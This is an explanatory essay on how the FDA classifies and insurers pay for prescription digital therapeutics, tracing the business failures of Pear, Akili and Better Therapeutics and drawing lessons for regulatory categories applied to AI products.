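# What the collapse of prescription digital therapeutics teaches about regulatory categories for AI products

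## How the United States authorizes and pays for treatment software

A prescription digital therapeutic is software, usually a phone app, that delivers a treatment itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes it as a medical device, and patients need a clinician's prescription to get it. Most of these products treat conditions in which behavior plays a large part, such as addiction, insomnia, depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They use lessons and exercises like those a therapist might assign. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023), a review written mostly by staff of Pear Therapeutics, identifies Pear's reSET as the first to make treatment claims. The FDA authorized reSET for substance use disorders in 2017. Pear and the other best-known makers went bankrupt, closed or were acquired in 2023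 and 2024, while the FDA kept authorizing new products.

That history bears on AI because governments are now sorting AI products into legal categories too. A category label, such as "prescription device", "wellness product" or "frontier model", places a product in a group with its own rules, which determine much of how a company tests the product, sells it and gets paid for it. The most demanding labels have always covered a small share of the market for treatment software. By November 2025 the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, while app stores offered tens of thousands of mental health apps, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's digital health advisory committee.

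### One course of treatment

Rejoyn, an app from the drug company Otsuka, is a fairly typical example. The FDA (2024) cleared it in March 2024 for adults aged 22 and over who have major depressive disorder and already take an antidepressant. Otsuka's *Rejoyn Digital Brochure* (December 2024) describes how patients get it. A clinician sends the prescription to one online pharmacy, CaryRx, on the same kind of form used for pills, with a quantity of one, no refills and a "dosage" of 70 days. The pharmacy charges the patient's credit or debit card, then sends an eight-digit access code by text and email. The patient downloads the app from Apple's or Google's store, sets up a profile and enters the code to unlock the treatment.

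For the next six weeks, the patient does an exercise and watches a video lesson three times a week, for a total of 18 of each. In the exercise, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, the app shows a series of faces and the patient has to recall which emotion each face expressed. The difficulty rises or falls with performance. The five-minute lessons are based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a form of talking therapy that trains people to change habits of thought and behavior. After each lesson, the patient does a task away from the phone or a guided audio activity. The exercises stop after six weeks, but the lessons stay open for four more, which accounts for the 70 days.

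Rejoyn does not track symptoms and cannot alert the prescriber if a patient gets worse. Some products involve the clinician more. reSET, a 12-week program of 61 therapy lessons, has a dashboard that shows the clinician which lessons the patient has finished and what cravings and drug use the patient has reported. Patients must master a quiz after most lessons. The FDA's decision summary for reSET, which the software consultancy Innolitics reproduces, also describes a virtual prize wheel that patients may spin after a lesson. Clinics can turn the winnings into real rewards.

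### A trade term spread over several device types

"Digital therapeutic" is the industry's own term. The Digital Therapeutics Alliance, a trade group, defined it as evidence-based treatment "driven by high-quality software programs" to prevent, manage or treat disease. *Characteristics and challenges of the clinical pipeline of digital therapeutics* (Patel and Butte, 2020) starts from this definition, which doesn't mention the FDA or prescriptions. The FDA file on Rejoyn gives "Prescription Digital Therapeutic" as the product's common name, but its legal classification is "Computerized Behavioral Therapy Device for Psychiatric Disorders".

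That longer name belongs to a device type, a numbered entry in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) with its own definition and requirements. There is no single type for digital therapeutics. As of July 2026, the eCFR's *Title 21* lists separate neurological treatment device types for software that treats psychiatric disorders, ADHD, fibromyalgia symptoms and disturbed sleep, alongside physical devices such as aneurysm clips and skull tongs. Software for gastrointestinal conditions is listed elsewhere in the code, as is the only type whose official name comes close to the trade term, described in CounselStack's *Diabetes digital behavioral therapeutic device* entry. The FDA (2026) issued separate guidance in October 2026 on apps that drug companies supply with their medicines.

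### Intended use, wellness products and enforcement discretion

US law counts software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body by other than chemical means. According to an FDA briefing paper, the agency determines this intended use from objective signs in what the company says about the product, how it designed the product and how it distributes it. Two apps with much the same exercises can therefore have different legal status because one company promises to treat an illness and the other does not. Patel and Butte argued in 2020 that it is often unclear whether a given product falls under the FDA at all, because classification depends on intended use and not on what the software can do.

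General wellness products are low-risk products that companies sell for healthy living, and the FDA does not regulate them as devices. Since December 2016, a statute has excluded from the definition of a device any software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with a disease. The FDA's guidance document *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version, goes somewhat further. It states that the agency does not intend even to examine whether a product is a device if the product is for wellness use only and poses little safety risk.

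The examples in that guidance show that a few words can change an app's category. An app may claim to manage stress or improve concentration. It may also name a condition if it ties the claim to healthy habits, for example by saying that tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". An app that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the wellness category. The FDA also warns that being covered by the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or that it works.

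Some products fall between wellness products and fully regulated devices. The FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements against them, even though they may legally be devices. This is called enforcement discretion. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), an FDA official's presentation to the same advisory committee, describes three apps in order of rising risk. The first gives daily motivational tips to reduce stress and is not a device. The second offers a "Skill of the Day" to help patients with diagnosed anxiety keep up coping techniques, and the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over it. The third provides computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside a clinician's care, and the FDA fully regulates it.

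### Classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only meet general controls, the basic duties that apply to nearly all devices, such as registering with the agency, reporting adverse events and running a quality system. Most need no review before sale. Class II devices pose moderate risk and usually must also meet special controls, which are requirements such as clinical data or labeling that apply to every device of a given type. Class III devices pose high risk and require premarket approval, in which the company must prove safety and effectiveness from scratch.

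A quirk of the law matters a great deal for new software. Any kind of device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 starts in class III automatically, however harmless it may be, and stays there until the FDA moves it. A company with a low- or moderate-risk product has two ways out:

- De Novo classification is the route for a new kind of device, one with nothing comparable already on the market. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a device type and writes the special controls for it, and later products can cite the device that opened the type.
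- 510(k) clearance, which takes its name from a section of the statute, is the route for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The earlier device is the predicate. The applicant compares its own product with the predicate in intended use, technology and, where necessary, performance.

"Authorization" here means permission by any of these routes, including premarket approval. News stories often call all such products "FDA-approved", but the term strictly applies only to those with premarket approval.

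reSET and Rejoyn illustrate how the two routes fit together. Pear asked for De Novo classification in May 2016, and the FDA's decision created the behavioral therapy type. Otsuka then named reSET as the predicate for Rejoyn. The two apps treat different disorders with different content, and Rejoyn has no clinician dashboard, but both are computerized behavioral therapy for a psychiatric disorder, and at that level of description their intended use is the same. Otsuka submitted a clinical trial to show that the remaining differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA accepted the comparison.

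The FDA created a separate device type for ADHD software. Akili Interactive filed a request for EndeavorRx, a treatment for children, in April 2020, and the FDA granted the request that June. The agency did not publish the regulation until September 2024, in *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024).

### What the FDA requires of two device types

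The behavioral therapy type, at 21 CFR 882.5801, and the ADHD type, at 21 CFR 882.5803, are both in class II. When the FDA creates a type, it lists the risks to health and matches each one with measures to reduce it. The table combines the lists from the FDA's reSET decision and its ADHD order. In the table, "software testing" means verification and validation, which check that the program meets its specification and serves its intended purpose.

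| Risk to health | Behavioral therapy (882.5801) | ADHD therapy (882.5803) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment does not work and the condition worsens | Clinical data; software testing and hazard analysis; labeling | Clinical testing; labeling |
| Software fails and delays access to treatment | Software testing and hazard analysis; labeling | Software testing; labeling |
| Patient uses the product wrongly | Labeling | Not listed |
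| Frustration, emotional reaction, dizziness, nausea, headache, eye strain or joint pain | Not listed | Clinical testing; software testing and hazard analysis; labeling |
| Seizure, screen addiction or poorer sleep | Not listed | Clinical testing; labeling |

The special controls make these measures mandatory. FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* reprints the controls for the behavioral therapy type. They require a company to supply clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioral therapy for the disorder and validate that model as the device implements it. Evidence that CBT works when a therapist delivers it is therefore not enough. The company must also document the software in detail. Labels must warn that the product is not a standalone therapy and does not replace medication, and the physician's label must summarize the clinical testing.

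The labeling requirements for ADHD software are much the same. Clinical testing must use a validated measure of the software's effect on ADHD or one of its symptoms, and must capture all adverse events. Neither regulation sets a minimum size of benefit or requires a sham control, an inactive app that looks like the real one and is given to the comparison group. However, the FDA briefing paper describes sham or active controls as typical in this field because so many patients in behavioral health trials improve on a placebo.

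The two types also differ in whether a product can be sold without a prescription. A device needs a prescription when it is not safe to use except under the supervision of a licensed practitioner. According to Watson and colleagues, the usual reasons are that the disease is serious, that a trained clinician has to make the diagnosis, or that someone has to check how the patient responds. To sell a device over the counter, the maker has to show the FDA that people can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber. A company that wants to switch a cleared prescription device to over-the-counter sale will probably have to file a new submission. The definition of the behavioral therapy type contains the words "prescription only", so an over-the-counter product cannot belong to it. The ADHD definition does not contain those words, so *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), another agency presentation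 to the committee, lists EndeavorOTC, an over-the-counter product for adults, in the same type as the prescription product for children.

### Authorization, billing code, coverage and payment

Authorization allows a company to sell a product, but three further decisions determine whether anyone other than the patient will pay for it. Discussions of this industry often treat all four decisions as one.

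The FDA decides whether to authorize a device by judging whether there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for its intended use. The agency does not consider the device's price or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

A billing code is an identifier that a pharmacy or clinic puts on a claim, and its only function is to let an insurer's computers recognize the item. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the public insurance program for older and some disabled Americans, issues codes for many products and supplies, and the American Medical Association maintains the codes for most services by doctors. Problems with these identifiers can still delay a product. When Patel and Butte wrote in 2020, pharmacies and insurers generally identified products by 11-digit numbers from the drug and health-product systems. The FDA had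 ruled that software would lose its eligibility for drug codes after September 2021, and the device identifier that makers could use instead had 14 digits, which many payers' systems were not ready to handle.

Coverage is an insurer's decision to pay for a product under stated conditions. Each insurer decides for itself which patients should get the product, after what other treatment, and whether the benefit justifies the cost. But the product must first fit a benefit category, a class of goods or services that a law or insurance contract allows the insurer to pay for. Congress sets the categories for Medicare, which cannot cover a product outside them, however strong its trial results. Private insurers have more freedom, including the freedom to refuse coverage. Psychiatric News' *Rejoyn* reported that UnitedHealthcare wrote in 2023 that OptumRx, the company that manages its drug benefits,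 would deny claims for all FDA-authorized digital apps starting that September. Because the refusal applied to every app, it cannot have rested on the evidence for any one of them.

Payment is the last step. For each claim, the insurer or a contractor that processes its claims determines whether the bill meets the conditions of coverage and how much the insurer owes. The insurer may pay nothing even for a covered product, for example because the clinician did not get approval in advance or the patient has not met the annual deductible. For Rejoyn, the pharmacy ran this check automatically when it received a prescription. At the end of 2024, patients without coverage owed $200 for the six-week treatment, or $50 with a discount code, and the *Rejoyn Digital Brochure* told clinicians that insurers might not pay.

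Different bodies make authorization and payment decisions, but one sometimes uses another's categories. Guerrieri told the committee that CMS's payment rules for 2025 applied to devices the FDA had authorized under 21 CFR 882.5801. The FDA had also authorized an ADHD app in the same risk class, but as a different type of device, so the rules did not cover it.

The top risk on both FDA lists is that a treatment does not work while the patient gets worse. This is an efficacy failure, meaning harm or waste that occurs because a product does not do what its maker claims. Capability risk is harm that occurs because a system can do something powerful, whether or not it works as advertised. An AI model that can break into a hospital's computer network carries this risk even if it is an excellent coding assistant, and better proof that it works as advertised would not make it safer.

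## The rise and failure of the companies, 2017 to 2026

The industry's reputation for failure comes mostly from three companies: Pear Therapeutics (addiction and insomnia), Akili Interactive (ADHD) and Better Therapeutics (type 2 diabetes). Each obtained FDA authorization, and each went public in 2021 or 2022 by merging with a shell company. By the middle of 2024, Pear was bankrupt, Better Therapeutics had closed and Akili had a new owner. Pear is the best documented case because it regularly published figures on how many of its prescriptions were paid for.

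### Pear Therapeutics

Corey McCann, a physician and neuroscientist who had worked in consulting and venture capital, started Pear in 2013 with three co-founders. According to *Pear Therapeutics' Failure*, a Stanford business school case (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023), McCann wanted to "drugify" cognitive experiences. The company's name refers to the pairing of drugs with software. Pear also took its business plan from the drug industry. It would run trials, get an authorization for each disease, and persuade clinicians to prescribe and then insurers to pay. Investors in such companies hoped for branded-drug prices without the development costs and with almost no risk of toxicity.

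Pear launched reSET in 2018, the year after its authorization. It launched reSET-O, for people in outpatient treatment for opioid addiction, in 2019 and Somryst, a nine-week program for chronic insomnia, in 2020. The drug company Novartis invested in Pear in 2018 and worked with it on apps for schizophrenia and multiple sclerosis. In a trial that Novartis published in January 2021, the schizophrenia app did no better than a placebo app. Most of Pear's revenue came from contracts to provide the two addiction apps to state Medicaid programs, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Somryst had less success with insurers, but consumers could buy it for about $899.

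Pear listed on Nasdaq in late 2021 through a merger valued at $1.6 billion. Fierce Biotech's *Pear pulped* compares that figure with the roughly $6 million Pear's assets later sold for. The comparison is a little misleading, because the $1.6 billion was a valuation agreed on by the merging companies, not cash invested. According to Pear's annual report for 2022, quoted by Tai and colleagues, the merger brought in $175.3 million before costs, and earlier sales of preferred stock had brought in $268.2 million. Investors therefore put in about $443 million, and Pear borrowed another $30 million.

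Pear began 2022 with a forecast of $22 million in revenue, about five times what it had earned in 2021. A new federal billing code for prescription behavioral therapy software took effect that April, and Pear told investors it was an important milestone. But sales grew more slowly than planned. Pear cut 25 jobs in the summer and another 59 in November. It also lowered its forecast to between $14 million and $16 million, blaming slow progress with commercial and government insurers, BioPharma Dive reported.

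Pear's revenue for the year was $12.7 million, according to its annual report. Of this, $10.4 million came from product sales, $1.4 million from a pilot with one state's Medicaid program, and $0.9 million from development work, mostly on a Japanese sleep app for SoftBank. Pear spent $79.6 million on selling and administration and $48 million on research, and its operating loss was $123.4 million. Its net loss was smaller, at $75.5 million, apparently because some of its liabilities depended on its share price and shrank as the price fell, a gain that brought in no cash.

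Pear filed its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2023), on March 31, 2023. The company had $43 million in cash, enough for about two more quarters, and had already announced it was looking for a buyer. On April 7 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court protection while it reorganizes or sells itself. Fierce Biotech's *Cut to the core* reported that about 170 people lost their jobs, including McCann, and about 15 stayed to run the sale. In a post that day, McCann blamed insurers, who can refuse to pay for treatments that work, and two years of difficult market conditions.

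### From prescription to revenue

Pear's own numbers allow at least a rough check of McCann's explanation. The company reported four measures each quarter: how many prescriptions clinicians wrote, what share of them patients filled, what share of the filled prescriptions anyone paid for, and the average price Pear received per paid prescription. Pear Therapeutics (2022) gives all four for the first quarter of 2022, along with the company's costs.

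| Step | Rate or price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions written | | 9,200 |
| Prescriptions filled | 57% of those written | 5,244 |
| Prescriptions paid for | 50% of those filled | 2,622 |
| Implied revenue | $1,353 for each one paid for | $3.5 million |
| Operating costs for the quarter | | $37.5 million |

The calculation is 9,200 × 0.57 × 0.50 × $1,353 ≈ $3.5 million, but Pear reported $2.7 million in revenue for the quarter. Timing probably accounts for most of the difference, because a company cannot book revenue for treatment it has yet to deliver. It records that money as deferred revenue, which rose by $0.6 million on Pear's balance sheet for the quarter.

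More prescriptions were lost at filling than at payment, but payment had the higher rate of loss. Patients never filled 3,956 prescriptions, or 43% of the total. Another 2,622, or 50% of those filled, went to patients who started treatment, but Pear received no payment for them. Only 28.5% of prescriptions were both filled and paid for.

The two losses do not cleanly separate patients' lack of interest from insurers' refusal to pay. Some patients may have given up because they heard that their insurance would not pay, and Pear would have counted their prescriptions as unfilled. But Pear was evidently willing to supply many patients without payment, so an insurer's refusal did not always prevent a prescription from being filled.

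Under what Pear called access agreements, a state or other buyer paid for access to the apps, and Pear converted the revenue into an "imputed" number of prescriptions that it included in its totals. These counted as filled by definition, and the money behind them was already under contract. The fill rate for ordinary prescriptions, which clinicians wrote one at a time, must therefore have been below 57%, and their payment rate was very likely below 50%.

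The last two rows of the table matter more than either percentage, because they show that Pear would have lost money even if patients had filled all 9,200 prescriptions and insurers had paid the average price for each. It would have received about $12.4 million, a third of its costs for the quarter. If it had also stopped all research, which cost $13.3 million, that revenue would have covered only about half of its remaining costs. To break even at $1,353 each, Pear needed roughly 27,700 paid prescriptions a quarter, more than ten times the number it had.

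For all of 2022, Pear expected 50,000 to 60,000 prescriptions. It forecast that 50% to 65% would be filled and that 50% to 65% of those would be paid for, at an average price of $1,150 to $1,350. The top of every range would have brought in $34 million. Costs for the year were about $136 million, so Pear was planning to lose around $100 million even in its best case.

Insurers may still share the blame. The number of prescriptions depends partly on coverage, because clinicians hesitate to prescribe what their patients may not be able to get. In its report to investors for the third quarter of 2022, reproduced by CapEdge, Pear listed uncertainty about reimbursement among the reasons clinicians are slow to change their practice. If a large insurer had agreed to pay for every prescription, clinicians might have written many more. But the arithmetic does rule out the explanation that Pear had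 enough demand and only failed to collect the money.

Growth up to that point had come mainly from a rising number of prescriptions. Pear Therapeutics reported more than 14,000 prescriptions for 2021, and patients filled about 51% of them. Product revenue that year was $3.7 million, or about $265 per prescription written, and rose to about $300 per prescription in the first quarter of 2022. Prescriptions were growing much faster than revenue per prescription, and the company's total spending that quarter was about $4,000 for each prescription written.

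### The sale of Pear's assets

Pear Therapeutics' assets sold for a total of $6.05 million at auction on May 18, 2023, according to the court filing cited by Hagen in *Pear Therapeutics assets sold for $6M at auction after bankruptcy*.

| Buyer | What it bought | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nox Health, a sleep care company | Somryst | $3.9 million |
| Harvest Bio | reSET, reSET-O, the PearConnect platform, trademarks, most products in development and a set of licensed patents | $2.03 million |
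| Click Therapeutics, a maker of treatment apps | Patents on Pear's development platform | $70,000 |
| Welt, a digital health company | A migraine program | $50,000 |

Pear owed about $32 million at the time, according to Axios (2023), so the sale covered less than a fifth of the debt. The addiction apps had brought in most of Pear's revenue, yet Harvest bought them and nearly everything else for about half the price of Somryst. Somryst may have sold for more because Nox already treated sleep disorders and could offer it to existing patients. A buyer of reSET would have had to renew Pear's contracts with state Medicaid programs or find some other way to get paid.

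PursueCare, which provides addiction treatment by video and phone, owned the addiction apps by December 2023, as Bloomberg News' *Telehealth Provider PursueCare Raises $20 Million, Buys Addiction Treatment Apps* reported. It had been the first telehealth provider in a program that Pear set up in 2022 to help patients find a prescriber. PursueCare announced the apps' return to use in October 2024.

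### What happened to patients and prescribers

When Pear filed for bankruptcy, it stopped accepting new prescriptions and providing refills, according to mHealthIntelligence's *Digital Therapeutics Provider Files for Bankruptcy, Cuts 92% of Workforce*. A clinician whose patient was partway through a 12-week course in April 2023 could not extend it or start a new patient. Pear said on its website that it hoped a buyer would keep supplying the products. PursueCare relaunched reSET and reSET-O about 18 months after the bankruptcy.

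Software is more exposed than a pill to the failure of its maker. If a drug company goes bankrupt, pharmacies can still dispense their remaining stock, and other manufacturers can often make the same compound. Pear's apps reached patients through Apple's and Google's stores and ran on other companies' infrastructure, and Pear had warned investors in 2022 that losing either would seriously damage the business. The apps also needed staff to fix faults and keep the clinician's dashboard running, and by mid-April 2023 Pear had about 15 employees left.

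The bankruptcy also hurt companies unrelated to Pear. Oklahoma's Medicaid program had signed an agreement with Pear in early 2022 that tied payment to results. After the bankruptcy, the program became cautious about digital therapeutics in general because of concerns about their stability and reliability, according to *Therapeutic Evaluation and Utilization Analysis of Mental Health Prescription Digital Therapeutics*. This worry is reasonable for an insurer, since the effort of training clinicians to use a product and setting up a way to pay for it is wasted if the maker disappears a year later.

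### Akili and Better Therapeutics

Akili's product, EndeavorRx, was the most widely publicized of the three because it was a video game that doctors could prescribe. Akili joined Nasdaq in August 2022, two years after the authorization, through a deal with a shell company that valued Akili at about $1 billion. By then technology shares had been falling for months.

On June 7, 2023, two months after Pear's bankruptcy, Akili launched EndeavorOTC, which uses the same technology as EndeavorRx but is sold to adults without a prescription. The app was free to download, with in-app purchases of $24.99 to $129.99, according to Tai and colleagues. Akili first sold it under a temporary FDA policy for COVID-19 that let companies market software for psychiatric disorders before the usual review. In September 2023 Akili announced that it would move its whole business from prescription to non-prescription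 products, and cut about 40% of its staff. The FDA authorized EndeavorOTC for over-the-counter sale in June 2024.

Selling directly to consumers removed two of the losses in Pear's calculation. Akili no longer needed a clinician to write a prescription or an insurer to approve it, and every customer paid. But it had to charge consumer prices and compete for attention with free and cheap apps. Even so, Virtual Therapeutics, a private company that makes games for mental health, bought Akili in July 2024 for about $34 million, roughly 3% of its valuation two years earlier.

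The prescription version of EndeavorRx has outlasted the strategy that was meant to replace it. It was still available in October 2026, at $99 for 30 days, according to *Coverage Policies, Benefit Routes, and Public Financial Terms for Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Lakhan, 2026). That is the kind of cash price consumers pay, far below the $1,353 that Pear received for a paid prescription.

Better Therapeutics had the shortest commercial life. It listed through a shell company in October 2021, before it had a product to sell. Its app, AspyreRx, delivers a form of cognitive behavioral therapy to adults with type 2 diabetes, and the FDA authorized it in July 2023 through De Novo classification. Eight months later, in March 2024, the company dismissed its staff and announced it would leave Nasdaq. It had spent years and most of its money getting AspyreRx authorized and had almost nothing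 left for sales. By 2025 Click Therapeutics owned AspyreRx and had also bought Pear's platform patents.

### Cheap money and shell companies

Part of this history would probably have happened under any system of regulation. The US Federal Reserve held interest rates near zero from March 2020 until March 2022. When safe investments pay almost nothing, investors are more willing to fund companies that may not make a profit for many years. By April 2023 the Federal Reserve's main rate was close to 5%, and companies like Pear, which needed outside money every year, found it much harder to raise.

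The shell companies made this worse. A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) has no business of its own. It sells shares to the public, holds the cash and looks for a private company to merge with, which then takes its place on the stock exchange. A SPAC's founders usually lose their stake if they don't complete a merger within about two years, so they have a strong reason to accept a deal, even at a high price. Ordinary investors can ask for their money back before the merger, so the merged company may end up with much less cash than the SPAC raised. SPAC mergers were a popular way for digital health firms to list in 2021, according to MobiHealthNews' *Pear Therapeutics exploring sale, other 'strategic alternatives'*.

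Listing this way also made it harder to raise money afterwards. In its report for the third quarter of 2022, Pear explained that a former shell company could not use the short registration form for selling new shares until at least a year after the merger. Other restrictions lasted three years. Pear expected these rules to make share sales slower, riskier and more expensive. In the same report, it said it would need substantial additional funding. It had held about $175 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2021 and spent about $37 million of that in the first quarter of 2022.

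Financing explains when these companies failed better than it explains why they failed and others did not. An October 2022 report by Rock Health, a digital health investor and research firm, found that listed digital therapeutics companies had done worse than other listed digital health companies, which faced the same interest rates. DarioHealth, which sells health programs to employers and insurers without a prescription, also had a large loss in 2022, $63.8 million on revenue of $27.7 million. But it had more than twice Pear's revenue and raised new funds. Investors had become choosier and apparently found the prescription companies less attractive. Cheap money had let Pear, Akili and Better Therapeutics grow for several years without showing that anyone would pay for their products at scale.

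### Which products remain

The FDA kept authorizing prescription digital therapeutics after Pear's bankruptcy, and other companies kept applying, so "collapse" is a fair description of what happened to these companies and their shareholders but a poor one of the product category. Lakhan lists 22 product families with an FDA authorization as of October 2026, seven of which need special hardware such as a headset or a sensor. The table shows six newer ones that run on an ordinary phone, tablet or computer. The filing year comes from the product's FDA number, and the last column gives the signs of supply that Lakhan recorded.

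| Product and maker | Condition | Filed | Supply in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoyn (Otsuka) | Major depressive disorder | 2023 | Product page still showed a $99 offer that had expired on June 30 |
| SleepioRx (Big Health) | Chronic insomnia | 2023 | Product website, but no clear price |
| DaylightRx (Big Health) | Generalized anxiety disorder | 2023 | No price recorded |
| CT-132 (Click Therapeutics) | Prevention of episodic migraine | 2024 | No price recorded |
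| LumosityRx (Lumos Labs) | Attention problems in ADHD | 2024 | Waitlist |
| Motivista, or CT-155 (Click Therapeutics) | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation | 2025 | No price recorded |

Authorization is therefore a bad guide to what patients can get. Rejoyn and SleepioRx appear to be available, but LumosityRx was not yet on general sale. It is unclear whether patients can get the other three. Lakhan did not check supply for every product, so a product may be available even if its price is missing. Among the products whose financial terms Lakhan examined, only the older EndeavorRx had a clearly current cash price.

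Several of the failed companies' products are still available under new owners. A study of app-store reviews, *Sentiment and Thematic Analysis of User Reviews for FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics*, found AspyreRx, reSET and reSET-O in the stores, along with EndeavorRx, Rejoyn and two others. It also confirmed that Mahana Therapeutics had withdrawn Parallel, its app for irritable bowel syndrome. The seven products in the final sample had a total of 247 English-language reviews, and only a quarter were positive. People who write reviews are not typical patients, but so few reviews for seven products suggests that few people use them. SleepioRx, DaylightRx and CT-132 had no public reviews, which the study attributed to restricted distribution or a recent launch.

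The makers of the six newer products all have another source of income, which Pear lacked. Otsuka is a large drug company and can treat Rejoyn as a small experiment. Lumos Labs sells consumers subscriptions to Lumosity, a brain-training game. Big Health built its business by selling insomnia and anxiety programs directly to employers and health plans. Click has developed products with drug companies, including Rejoyn with Otsuka and CT-155 with Boehringer Ingelheim. These companies can keep a prescription product going while very few insurers pay for it, but no company has yet shown that it can support itself on prescriptions alone.

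## The view that the products worked and insurers had no way to pay

The makers of prescription digital therapeutics and their trade associations blame the payment system. They say the FDA had found the products safe and effective and clinicians were willing to prescribe them, but insurers had no way to pay for software as a treatment. McCann made this case when Pear went bankrupt. *Now that digital therapeutics have Medicare coverage, the real test begins* (Healthcare Brew, 2025) reports that Akili gave up on prescriptions after similar resistance from insurers. *Policy and Reimbursement Strategies to Improve Patient Access to Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Molnar and Reilly, 2025) blames outdated payment policies and calls for a dedicated Medicare benefit. Molnar and Reilly are both officers of the American Telemedicine Association, the trade group whose lobbying arm took over the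 Digital Therapeutics Alliance in 2025.

Drugs have routes to insurance coverage that prescription apps lack, however well either product works. Suppose a drug and an app for opioid addiction get the same trial results and the FDA allows both to be sold. The drug gets an 11-digit code and an entry in the databases that pharmacies use. Its maker can join the federal Medicaid rebate program, and states must then cover nearly all of that company's drugs. Medicare's drug plans can add the drug to their lists right away. The app gets none of this. The American Telemedicine Association (2025) argues that it deserves similar treatment because it too has been through FDA review and needs a prescription.

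### Why a missing category blocks payment

The Social Security Act lists Medicare's benefit categories. CMS interprets the list but cannot add to it, so an app that patients use at home has to fit a category Congress wrote for something else. The drug benefit covers drugs, biological products and a few related supplies, but the FDA authorizes these apps as devices. Durable medical equipment, such as wheelchairs and home oxygen machines, must be of little use to a healthy person, which rules out a phone. Medicare also pays for supplies that a clinician provides during treatment, but the clinician would have to buy the app first and use it as part of ongoing care.

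Medicare considers whether a treatment is reasonable and necessary for a given patient only if the product fits a benefit category. Neither a billing code nor another trial can make it fit. Unlike the trade associations, CMS had nothing to gain from making this argument, but it accepted much of it in 2024, when it proposed to pay for some mental health apps as supplies to a clinician's service. Axios' *Medicare proposes payment for digital mental health therapies* (2024) quotes the agency's statement that most similar products "might require a new statutory Medicare benefit category".

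But Medicare mainly serves people over 65, while Pear's biggest customers were Medicaid programs and Akili's first product was for children. The argument explains what happened to those companies only if private insurers follow Medicare. They have a practical reason to, since an insurer that waits can use Medicare's codes, rates and conditions instead of creating its own. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Building Value into Reimbursement for Prescription Digital Therapeutics* also links the missing category to limited coverage by public and private insurers.

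The best evidence for this step comes from people who work for insurers. In March 2024 the Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy (AMCP), a professional association, brought together seven experts from commercial health plans, drug benefit managers and state Medicaid programs. AMCP's *Operational Readiness for Covering Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (2024) reports that several of them said commercial insurers don't cover these products because "they don't have to". They expected a federal payment scheme to put pressure on private plans. Boehringer Ingelheim, Click's partner on CT-155, sponsored the session. But the remark also suggests that private insurers could have paid all along and lacked a reason to, which is a different problem from Medicare's legal bar.

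### Drug, device or service

Most private insurance has two separate payment systems. The pharmacy benefit pays for what patients pick up or order from a pharmacy, and the medical benefit pays for care from clinicians and hospitals and for most devices. The table draws on AMCP's focus group and on AJMC's *Payer Perspectives on Prescription Digital Therapeutics for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025), an interview with Paul Jeffrey, a pharmacist at MassHealth, the Massachusetts Medicaid program.

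| | Pharmacy benefit | Medical benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the product | A pharmacy and therapeutics committee, which is used to drug trials | A medical benefit team |
| Identifier on the claim | Usually an 11-digit national drug code | A procedure or supply code |
| When the insurer settles the claim | Immediately, at the point of sale | Often 30 to 90 days later |
| What the patient knows about the cost | The exact charge before treatment starts | Sometimes nothing until the bill arrives |
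| Who does the paperwork | Mostly the pharmacy | The clinician's office, which may also carry the risk of not being paid |
| Who teaches the patient to use it | Mostly the app itself | Clinic staff, if they have time |

The way patients use a prescription app fits the pharmacy benefit, but its legal status as a device fits the medical benefit. As a result, according to AMCP's experts, many pharmacy committees don't know the FDA's routes for devices and are wary of 510(k) clearance in particular, because it generally doesn't require a clinical trial. They also said that some plans aren't sure whether the committee should review devices at all. In some cases neither the committee nor the medical team reviews the app, so it goes uncovered without anyone having decided against it. This gap in review is probably the strongest practical point in the makers' favor.

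The billing codes also fit these products poorly. By 2022 CMS had created two supply codes for them, one for cognitive behavioral therapy and one for visual therapy. Insurers use these codes mainly to pay clinicians, and pharmacy computers generally don't process them. The codes are also so broad that very different products look identical on a claim. Without a drug code, an app doesn't qualify for the Medicaid rebate program, which makes it less attractive to states. The experts preferred to make the apps "look like a drug" by giving them their own 11-digit digital codes and listing them in the pharmacy databases.

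### The bill in Congress

The Access to Prescription Digital Therapeutics Act of 2025 would deal with the Medicare problem directly, by adding these products to the list of medical services in the Social Security Act. A product would qualify if it met four conditions:

- The FDA has authorized it through 510(k) clearance, De Novo classification or premarket approval.
- Its authorized use is to prevent, manage or treat a disease, condition or disorder.
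- It achieves its result primarily through software.
- It is a prescription device.

CMS would have a year to work out how to pay manufacturers, either once per course or periodically. In setting amounts, it would have to consider the product's original list price and the volume-weighted median price that private insurers pay. Manufacturers would report those private prices and the number of users every year, and could be fined up to $10,000 a day for failing to report or for misreporting. CMS would also have two years to give each product its own code, and would use temporary codes until then. The pricing method is weak when few private insurers pay for a product, because the median is then based on very little data and the list price is one the company chose itself.

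Under the bill, Medicare would still cover only treatments that are reasonable and necessary, so CMS or its contractors could refuse to pay for an authorized app if they found its evidence too weak. The bill would also add the products to the list of services that state Medicaid programs may cover. Each state would decide whether to cover them for adults, but federal law already entitles children on Medicaid to any medically necessary service on the list. EndeavorRx might therefore gain more from the Medicaid clause than from the Medicare one.

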